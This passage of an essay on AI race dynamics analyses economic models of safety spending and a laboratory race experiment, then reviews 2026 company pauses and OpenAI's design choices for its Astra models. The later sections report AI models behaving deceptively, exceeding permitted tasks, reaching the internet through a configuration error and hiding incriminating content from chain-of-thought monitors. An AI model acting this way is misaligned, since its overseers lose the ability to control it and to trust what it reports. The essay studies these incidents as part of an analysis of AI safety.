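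| Danger per unit of performance (*c*) | One company: performance and risk | Two rivals: performance and risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5, 50% | 6, 60% |
| 0.05 | 10, 50% | 10, 50% |
| 0.02 | 10, 20% | 10, 20% |

Rivalry adds 10 percentage points of risk below the ceiling, but it also makes companies reach the ceiling sooner as *c* falls. Two rivals reach it at 0.06 and a single company at 0.05, so halving *c* from 0.10 lowers total risk when there are two companies and leaves it unchanged when there is one.

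The cancellation is complete in this example because safety research reduces the danger by the same proportion at every level of performance. Whatever *c* is, a company that accepts twice the risk can have twice the performance. If the breakthrough instead cut the risk of any system by 20 percentage points, a lone company with *c* at 0.10 would raise performance from 5 to 6 and end up with a risk of 40%, because the added performance would offset half of the reduction.

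### Small and large advances

The published model has the same general pattern. Modeling Cooperation describes a case in which safety insights don't raise total safety until the cost of alignment has fallen far enough for companies to reach a ceiling, which the group calls a performance boundary. If companies are already somewhat careful and operate well below this boundary, small advances may make them more reckless, and only the largest advances are guaranteed to help.

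Safety research may be most useful when companies care little about safety. Such companies already build the most capable systems they can, so they can't give up the added safety in exchange for more performance.

In the model, a safety advance can even raise total risk, but according to Modeling Cooperation, this happens only if the advance applies at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. The group considers both assumptions quite restrictive and the result highly unlikely in practice.

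Risk can also rise in the invented example for another reason. Suppose a catastrophe would also cost the lone company a fixed 5 units, perhaps in damages. The company then maximises *p*(1 − *cp*) − 5*cp*, and the best performance is (1 − 5*c*)/(2*c*). With *c* at 0.10, the risk is 25%, half what it would be without the damages. When *c* falls to 0.05, the risk rises to 37.5%, because the system is now worth so much more that a fixed loss deters the company less. With *c* at 0.02, the company reaches the ceiling on performance and the risk drops to 20%, below its starting level. The rise would disappear if the damages grew in proportion to the value of the system.

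Whether a safety advance helps depends on what currently stops companies from building more capable systems. If they are limited by chips, money and ideas, they are already building the most capable systems they can, so the advance lowers total risk. If they are holding back because they fear what a more capable system might do, they will use some of the safety gain to increase capability.

It is hard to tell whether caution is what limits the leading AI companies' pace in 2026. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of several rivals soon voiced support. People who call for a slowdown presumably think the industry is moving faster than is safe, which suggests that caution isn't yet what limits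 it. But if such calls succeed, companies will be holding back out of caution, and a later safety breakthrough could become a reason to speed up again.

Safety research can also move the ceiling. Modeling Cooperation acknowledges that its model leaves this out. It expects that moving the ceiling would lead to some risk compensation, though less than among companies far below the ceiling. The ceiling might move, for example, if AI companies trained their models on ARIA's verification tools, as Dalrymple hopes they would.

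### What skimping buys in a race

An older model suggests that cheaper safety helps even when developers are far from full safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes *n* teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

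A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for *enmity*. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and all teams have chosen the same safety level *s*. One team considers reducing its safety by a tiny amount *ε*.

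- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s*, or *es*, so the team expects to gain *εes*/*µ*.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it now runs an extra risk *ε* of disaster, so it expects to lose *ε*/*n*.

The teams are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none of them can do better by changing its choice alone, when the gain equals the loss. This gives *s* = *µ*/(*en*), and therefore

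probability of disaster = 1 − *µ*/(*en*)

as long as *µ* is smaller than *en*. Otherwise every team chooses complete safety and the probability is zero.

With *µ* = 1 and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance drops to zero with two teams and 60% with five.

The formula has no separate term for the difficulty of making AI safe, but *µ* can represent it. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, interpret *µ* as how hard it is to build the AI compared with how hard it is to make it fully safe. On that interpretation, making safety half as hard to achieve doubles *µ*. For the five bitter rivals, the chance of disaster then falls from 80% to 60%. Each team gives up exactly as much capability for safety as before and gets twice as much safety in return, so there is no risk compensation.

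The two models give different results because they are built on different assumptions about what a developer gains by taking risks. In the race, a team that skips precautions saves the resources they would have required. When precautions require few resources, skipping them barely improves the team's position against a rival who may be far more or far less talented. In the invented example, accepting twice the risk always doubles performance, however good safety methods become. So a safety method seems more likely to lower total risk if it leaves developers little to gain by taking risks. Armstrong and colleagues similarly suggest directing research towards approaches in which developers gain little from risk-taking.

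In practice, there is probably some of both. A company that drops a slow approval step saves a limited amount of time. But if a new monitoring method lets companies run agents unsupervised for a month rather than a day, they may take on more ambitious work, which creates more chances for something to go wrong.

Information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, maximum enmity and *µ* = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% when nobody knows anything and 67% when everybody's capability is public. The leading team then chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, so if the runner-up is close behind, it takes hardly any precautions. (In the laboratory, as the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) indicates, it was falling behind that pushed people towards the unsafe choice.)

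### Three labs and a common rule

In Armstrong's model, teams choose once. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Texas A&M economist Li Gan, adds time, which matters because safety researchers can learn more while capability advances slowly. In Gan's model, each lab divides its compute among serving customers, researching capability, and researching safety, so using more for one leaves less for the others.

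The scenario covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Danger rises with capability, and every month of safety research reduces it. At the usual rate, a year of research cuts the danger of any given system to about 36% of what it would have been. Eighteen months cut it to about a fifth, and 69 months to less than a hundredth.

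When three racing labs each put half of their compute into capability research and 5% into safety, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If a shared rule instead sets the same capability research share for all three, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 5.8%. That share is only 0.06% of their compute, so the rule is close to a halt.

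The labs would do better under the common rule even by their own standards, since a catastrophe at one destroys the prospects of all three. To explain why they race anyway, Gan asks how much danger a month of delay must remove before a lab accepts the delay. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole period.

Finishing a month earlier is worth 2.75% to a lab: 0.25% because it gets its payoff sooner, and 2.5% because it becomes more likely to win the commercial prize. A lab that slows down alone removes only a third of the danger that all three would remove by slowing down together, so it accepts a month's delay only if the same delay by all three would cut the hazard by at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%. Under the common rule, a cut of 0.25% is enough, because somebody wins the prize whatever the pace and the labs count all of the danger.

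### More safety research, faster racing

Gan also tests what happens when every lab has to spend more of its compute on safety.

| Compute spent on safety by every lab | Compute that racing labs put into capability research | Chance of catastrophe, racing | Chance of catastrophe, common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

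Spending five times as much on safety lowers the risk by 21 percentage points, even though the labs race harder. A common rule on research, with no extra spending on safety, lowers it by 69 percentage points. Gan concludes that audits can reduce risk without slowing the race. He applies this conclusion to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that covers safety controls but not speed.

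In the last row, the labs put every chip that isn't in safety research into capability and leave none for customers. They can do this because, in the model, they get no income from customers during the takeoff period. A real company that depends on subscriptions couldn't, so its response to a safety requirement might be milder than the one in the table.

Gan's test of more productive safety research is closer to this section's question. If researchers learned 25% more from each month of safety work and the labs kept their pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs raise the share of compute they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. Across the cases Gan reports, faster racing cancels 26–34% of the reduction in risk. When safety research is twice as productive, the chance of catastrophe is 44% with faster racing, compared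 with about 32% at the old pace. By then the labs are using all the compute they can spare for capability research, a limit that corresponds to the performance ceiling.

So risk compensation occurs in this model but offsets only about a third of the benefit. Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), includes a case with no risk compensation. In that case, a regulator oversees a single lab and takes the extra safety compute from the lab's customers, so that every capability arrives on the same date as before. The lab can't use the improvement to go faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%.

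These percentages depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. He took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI scenarios. He also assumed that racing labs put half of their compute into research, and adjusted how strongly the prize rewards speed until the labs in the model chose to do so. The 69 months and 5.8% are the model's results from those inputs. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points rather than 69.

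The benefit of waiting is also partly an assumption. Gan sets the rate of safety learning so that a 12-month pause at the beginning cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, again following the AI Futures Project's example. If waiting taught researchers nothing, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and neither racing labs nor labs following the common rule would do it. If the common rule can delay the finish by at most a year, the lowest chance of catastrophe it can achieve is 47%. The direction of the comparison between racing and coordination is more trustworthy than any single number, because it stays the same when Gan varies the length of the takeoff period and most of the other inputs.

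### When danger restrains rivals

The labs in Gan's model fail to restrain themselves, but Fudenberg and Koh find conditions under which two profit-seeking firms would show restraint without any government. Each firm can see what the other is doing and can change its speed at any moment, from 0 (a complete pause) to a maximum of 1. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, rises at a constant speed *g*, which is less than 1. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it goes beyond, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

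The firms may race at full speed forever, or they may *pace*, which means advancing together along the threshold. Which they do depends on three quantities: the hazard *λ*, the rate at which disasters happen to firms beyond the threshold; *α*, the rate at which a firm's profit grows as its own capability rises; and *β*, the rate at which its profit shrinks as its rival's capability rises.

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms can't sustain permanent pacing, because either would gain by racing.
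- If *λ* is between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing are possible, and which one happens depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is still possible and permanent racing is not. A firm would gain by dropping back to the threshold for a while, even against a rival that never slows down.

(When the hazard grows with the distance beyond the threshold, *λ* is the constant hazard that would make racing equally attractive.)

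Better safety research can mean two things here, and they have opposite effects. One is faster research. Suppose that *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, which give limits of 0.5 and 1, and that the hazard is 0.6. The hazard lies between the limits, so the firms may race or pace. If researchers speed up, so that the threshold rises at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the limits fall to 0.2 and 0.4. The hazard is now above both limits, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because the firms gain less by running ahead of a threshold that is rising faster.

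Now suppose that researchers leave the threshold alone and halve the danger of being beyond it, from 0.6 to 0.3. That is below the lower limit, so pacing collapses. Two firms that might have advanced together without any danger now race, and since they remain beyond the threshold for ever, a disaster is only a matter of time. Safety has improved in the sense that each month beyond the threshold is half as dangerous, and yet total risk may have gone from nothing to near certainty. (The numbers are only an illustration, but the direction follows from Fudenberg and Koh's conditions.)

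This affects which kind of safety work to prefer. A method that makes a more capable system safe to build is like a faster threshold, while one that makes an accident with an unsafe system less likely to be fatal is like a lower hazard. Emergency shutdown tools, stronger cyber defences and ARIA's recent turn towards making society more resilient mostly lower the hazard. They help if rivals are going to race anyway, but they could also weaken the fear that keeps rivals cautious.

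Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard grows in proportion to the distance beyond the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as capability possibly could. Racing firms then move beyond the threshold so slowly that they face little danger for a long time. But the firms in the model care only about their own profits. If they gave some weight to harm to others, pacing would be easier to sustain.

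Information about rivals has the opposite effect in this model from the one Armstrong found. If a firm can hide its latest capabilities until it deploys them, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes pacing harder to sustain. Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can use information about a rival only to decide how much safety to sacrifice to win, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival's sprint with their own, and that prospect helps deter sprinting. AI companies release new systems repeatedly and watch one another closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems to describe them better, at least until one company gets a lead that nobody can close.

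### The number of competitors

Research on the number of firms in the race gives a further reason to doubt that a safety gain will survive competition. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which makes it more likely to build AGI first, and safety, which makes its AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe. If the same total resources are divided among more firms, the industry devotes more of them to speed, and the resulting AGI is more dangerous. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses a similar division between safety and performance to study compute prices and subsidies.

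With enough firms, the race continues even when winning it has a negative expected value. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win. A firm could believe that the whole race is a mistake and still gain nothing by leaving it.

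Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the danger also depends on the number of firms. They reduce it on one side of a critical number and increase it on the other. The Harris article says they may help when there are few competitors, because each firm then has room to spend on safety as well as speed. Cheaper safety is similar to a larger budget in that it frees resources a firm can spend on safety or speed, though the two aren't quite the same. If the comparison holds, the same breakthrough could make an industry of two or three firms safer and a crowded one more dangerous.

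The models differ on whether one firm can improve matters by holding back. UChicago Harris reports that if one company credibly commits to slower and safer development, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a little restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps anyway, and by speeding up if it is small. His baseline is exactly at the threshold between these cases, so a slight slowdown by one lab has no effect on the others.

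In that baseline, a drastic slowdown by one lab does lower the risk. If one of the three labs cuts its research to the 0.06% that the common rule would set, the other two go from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is a little over a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three labs.

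## What have people and AI companies chosen when both options were open?

The labs in those models always choose the option with the higher calculated payoff. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had real people make a similar choice for small sums of money. Between June 2024 and July 2025, they recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each played a company in a technological race against one other participant.

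### A race in the laboratory

In every round, the two players chose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points each round: 2 each if both players chose it, compared with 1 each if both chose Safe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so the average length was about nine. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

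A winner who had chosen Unsafe could also lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. The same rule applied to players who tied, but losers ran no risk.

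The three columns of expected points in the table below follow from the rules for a race of exactly nine rounds. The last column shows what the players did from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Points each if both are always Safe | Points each if both are always Unsafe | Points for choosing Unsafe once against a rival who is always Safe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.2 | 64.0% |
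| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 103.0 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 99.4 | 56.4% |

In the two riskier groups, a pair that always chose Safe would do far better than a pair that never did. But a single Unsafe choice was enough to beat a Safe rival to the whole prize, and even at the highest setting that choice carried only a 10% chance of losing the prize. This may partly explain why players reacted so little to the difference between 60% and 90%.

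Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. To measure that attitude, they had each participant pick one of six gambles before the race, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. The gamble people picked did not predict how they played.

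The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the first players behaved. This group chose Unsafe significantly more often than the others in a simple comparison, but the difference was not significant after adjustment for sex, age, nationality and attitude to risk. The adjustment matters because about two-thirds of this group came from South Africa, compared with under a quarter of the 60% group.

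After the data did not support their predictions, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 people. The best predictor of a choice was the rival's previous move. In a simple analysis, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. In the type of regression they had registered in advance, the effect was smaller and just missed statistical significance. People who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

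The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was barely significant, and in only one version of the main analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the pattern was, if anything, reversed. Neither result deserves much confidence until someone repeats the experiment with new participants and registers these predictions in advance.

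The players weren't developers, and they played for a few pounds, far less than a company has at stake. A setback also hurt only the person who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone. Shared harm could make people choose Safe more often, out of concern for others. It could also make them choose it less often because, as Dziuda points out about real firms, someone who will suffer from a rival's disaster anyway has less to lose by joining the race. Every pair was competing, so the experiment can't show what people would do without a rival.

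The experiment's most important limit for the question of feasibility is that Safe was equally slow in every group, so it doesn't show what happens when researchers make the safer option faster. But even when people bore all the risk themselves, they turned down Safe more than half the time, though they knew about it and could have chosen it at any moment.

Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which players imitate profitable strategies. When imitation was strong and the maximum risk was 10%, players who always chose Unsafe came to dominate. At 60%, players who started with Unsafe and then copied their rival dominated, and at 90%, those who started with Safe and then copied did. The simulation fitted the real players best when imitation was weak and behaviour noisy, so it describes them only loosely. But AI companies have written something like these copying strategies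 into their policies.

### Promises that depend on a rival

OpenAI updated its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), an episode from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, cites this clause as evidence that rivalry limits how far companies will restrain themselves. In February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

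OpenAI's clause depends on what a rival does, and Anthropic's depends on how close a rival is. Both resemble the patterns that Fernández Domingos and Han found. Anthropic's also resembles Armstrong's race, in which the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows.

Neither company was choosing between two designs when it made these changes. A developer with no safer design ready can pause, but it loses all the time the pause lasts. A safer design with little competitive disadvantage would let the same company stay careful without falling behind. So the clauses show that both companies limit what they will give up for safety, but not that either would refuse a safer design that required little sacrifice.

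Companies can also easily revise their promises. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that most such risk management remains voluntary.

### Agents kept coming

After Bengio and Aguirre published their proposals in early 2025, the leading companies kept building agents. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained the model on more than 100,000 chips, in its largest training run so far, and that the model brings agents closer to doing complex professional work on their own. Three days later, in *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI restated its aim of building an automated AI researcher.

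Nobody had a finished safer design for AI companies to reject. It is more telling that the leading companies put their main effort into agents, even though they have far more money and compute than LawZero and could have tried to develop a safer design themselves if they had wanted one badly enough. They may not care much for the alternative, or they may only doubt that it would work.

### Pauses, and what came after them

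OpenAI also stopped or slowed its work several times that year. In July, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described OpenAI's small internal trial of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

A larger pause followed the Hugging Face incident. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for results, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it studied smaller ones. OpenAI says the new security standards caused great cost and delays. Monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the monitored work. Fortune (2026)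 cites an outside estimate that investigating the attack took $4 million to $15 million of compute, and reports that other research and work on customer products continued during the pause.

OpenAI resumed building the same kind of agent, with stronger containment. The pause was short, and Astra came out sixteen days after the announcement. 80,000 Hours recounts that OpenAI released it even though the researchers who tested it had said they couldn't tell whether it was safe. The extra monitoring, however, is a lasting expense, and OpenAI accepted it though no law required it. A company that will use a fifth more compute for part of its work might also accept a safer design with about that much overhead, at least soon after an accident.

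Anthropic held back in the same period. In its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The weaker promise of February evidently did not prevent this restraint. The two companies may have been copying each other's caution, as the players in the experiment did, but each had also recently learned that its own models had broken into other organisations' systems, which alone was enough reason for caution.

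OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for a third time after finding on 20 September that a research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet. This time it resumed, on 1 October, with live internet access barred, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* describes the replacement, a closed environment in which agents practise browsing on stored copies of web pages. OpenAI called this "the responsible approach".

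OpenAI could have repaired the error and put its agents back on the live internet, but it chose a safer option. It gave up some realism in training to reduce the chance that an agent would do damage before anyone had approved it for release. The change applies only to training, and the finished product is still meant to act on the real internet for customers. The safer option also let OpenAI resume training, so it was faster than the pause it replaced. METR and Redwood Research, which had reviewed OpenAI's internal safeguards earlier in the year and found weaknesses, said in late October that they had not verified its repairs.

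### The model that OpenAI didn't release

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a more expensive form of restraint, because the model was nearly ready to sell and OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor, and that the model tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off.

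OpenAI also had a safer option, which was to keep selling GPT-6 Astra. Choosing it left the company with nothing new to offer just as a rival released a new model. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 on the same day. In the experiment, a rival's advance was a reason to take more risk, but OpenAI still held back.

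But an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its actions is also a bad product. Customers would have found out, and OpenAI already faced a Senate hearing on rogue agents and a lawsuit from Florida's attorney general. In terms of the switching condition, OpenAI's own expected loss was unusually large and easy to see. A danger that falls mostly on other people, or that nobody has yet witnessed, might not have stopped the release. OpenAI also kept the underlying model and plans to train it further, so it postponed these agents rather than replacing them with another design.

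The other pauses also came after an accident or a failed test, when the danger had become specific and the company could expect blame. These cases don't show whether a company would give up as much to avoid a danger supported only by argument.

### The choice inside Astra

OpenAI's 2026 decision about how Astra reasons comes close to a direct choice between a safer and a riskier design.

A reasoning model normally passes its data once through a stack of layers, writes a small piece of text, and feeds that text back in to produce the next piece. The accumulated text is the chain of thought. For part of Astra, OpenAI used recurrent depth, or a looped Transformer, in which the data goes through the same block of layers several times before the model writes anything. Some of the reasoning therefore happens as numbers that nobody can read. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's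 Astra model...*, cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. He adds that hidden reasoning is also commercially attractive because it makes it harder for a competitor to train a cheap imitation on the model's output.

The ordinary architecture was feasible, since the industry had been selling models built on it for years. The safety tax was the savings OpenAI would have given up by staying with it. OpenAI chose something in between. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues said they had limited the looping so that Astra's reasoning would stay legible.

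Astra's reasoning did become less legible. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can control what it writes in its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol could, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. It is unclear how much of this comes from the looping. Pachocki expected monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, and OpenAI later published evidence for part of that view.

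OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) examines two warning signs: how well a model solves problems without writing out any reasoning, and how well it can change its written reasoning on request. Models that predicted text better could do more without written reasoning, and so could models with certain changes of architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Most of these are ordinary ways of making a model more capable. If OpenAI had refused to loop anything, it would probably still have ended up with a model that was somewhat harder to read, and it expects the trend to continue as systems become more intelligent.

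Both measures are imperfect. Inc. Russia notes that in some tests, models with more control over their written reasoning were no better at getting past monitors. It also links the loss of transparency to the wish to save on compute. OpenAI had already found that a smaller model that reasons at greater length is easier to monitor, and any company willing to pay for the extra computation can still choose that option.

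OpenAI's response to the charge that it chose the riskier design is that Astra behaves better. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that, on a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without the usual safeguards, and Astra never did. If those results hold in ordinary use, Astra could be the less dangerous model even though it is harder to check. But these are OpenAI's own tests, and written reasoning is one of the few ways to discover what such tests have missed. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that investigators had depended on such reasoning to reconstruct the July attack.

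### What the companies say they want

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it. Pachocki was a co-author, as Gizmodo points out, and so was Joe Benton of Anthropic. OpenAI still describes preserving readable reasoning as a core goal of its research. Benton's co-authorship is weaker evidence of Anthropic's position than a commitment from the company would be.

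Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote that if the first press report about Astra was right, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. That is too strong if he meant the 2025 recommendation, which asked developers to weigh a design's effect on readability, not to reject every design that reduced it. OpenAI can say that it weighed the effect and limited the looping. The wish for readable reasoning may be sincere, but a company that promises only to consider readability can still choose a less readable design.

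Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, the first two authors of that paper. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that the three had been raising concerns about the readability of the company's models. OpenAI says that they mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with speaking out, which the researchers dispute. We don't know who is right, so we can't count the episode as a choice against the safer design. It may still affect later choices, because in Redwood's account, safety measures get adopted partly through worried employees bargaining with their company. Employees who fear for their jobs bargain less.

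On 16 November OpenAI opened itself to more outside scrutiny by signing agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Among other claims, they will examine whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to work against the developer. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give outsiders the same access as employees. Anthropic, which made that pledge first, named the consultancy Accenture as its first evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had warned against such commercial ties.

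Several experts who spoke to Kahn worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Once one leading company has shown that looping works and saves money, others have a reason to use it and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide technical standard.

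## Is it enough if most developers choose the safer design?

Even if OpenAI, Anthropic and most of their rivals adopted a safer design, somebody else could still build an unsafe one. The pseudonymous blogger dynomight illustrates this with a short story in *The second system problem*. In the story, you solve the extremely difficult problem of building an AI that would never hurt anyone. The narrator sees how good it is and decides to build one too, but is sloppy about safety, and the narrator's AI kills everybody.

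The story is a reply to a common argument, which is roughly that superhuman AI is dangerous by default but careful people can work out how to make it safe, so they should do that immediately and then we will be safe. Dynomight accepts both premises but denies that the conclusion follows. If AI is dangerous by default, somebody also has to make sure that nobody anywhere ever builds an unsafe one. The obvious means are regulation, secrecy, limits on hardware and mass surveillance, and Dynomight thinks these have little to do with the technical work of making AI safe and may be harder. This perhaps overstates the separation, since a safe substitute could make a rule easier to agree on, as ARIA originally hoped, though somebody would still have to enforce it.

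### A weapon that anyone could make

Dynomight starts from a thought experiment in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery would have been enough. In this scenario, the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, sees the danger and wants other physicists to stop publishing. But to persuade them he has to explain the danger, which spreads the secret. A government could close the physics departments or confiscate all the glass, but eventually somebody would leak or rediscover the method. People would then destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom, or to see what would happen.

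Almost nobody in this world wants to blow up a city, but Bostrom argues that in a large enough population a few people will want to, and the technology lets each of them do it. He doesn't claim to know that such an invention is possible.

An unsafe AI design is much harder to build than the glass bomb, so far fewer people could do it, but they could cause a disaster without wanting one. Bostrom's example of a nuclear test fits them better. Suppose physicists in 1945 had calculated a 1% chance that the test would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to settle the question. The leaders of the Manhattan Project might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. Some AI developers may also want an outcome that others dread. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* mentions people who would like superintelligent machines to replace humanity.

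### The chance of at least one holdout

Suppose that *n* developers are able to build a very powerful system, and that each independently builds the unsafe design with probability *q*. The chance that they all avoid it is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so

probability of at least one unsafe system = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

| Chance that each developer builds the unsafe design | Average number of unsafe systems among 20 | At least one among 20 | At least one among 5 | At least five among 20 |
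|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | over 99.9% | 97% | 99% |
| 10% | 2 | 88% | 41% | 4% |
| 5% | 1 | 64% | 23% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 0.2 | 18% | 5% | under 0.001% |

If a new safer design cuts the chance that each of 20 developers builds the unsafe one from 50% to 10%, the average number of unsafe systems falls from ten to two. But the chance that at least one developer builds an unsafe system only falls from near certainty to 88%. To reduce that chance to 10%, each developer would have to be about 99.5% likely to choose the safer design. If there were only five developers, each would have to be 98% likely to choose it.

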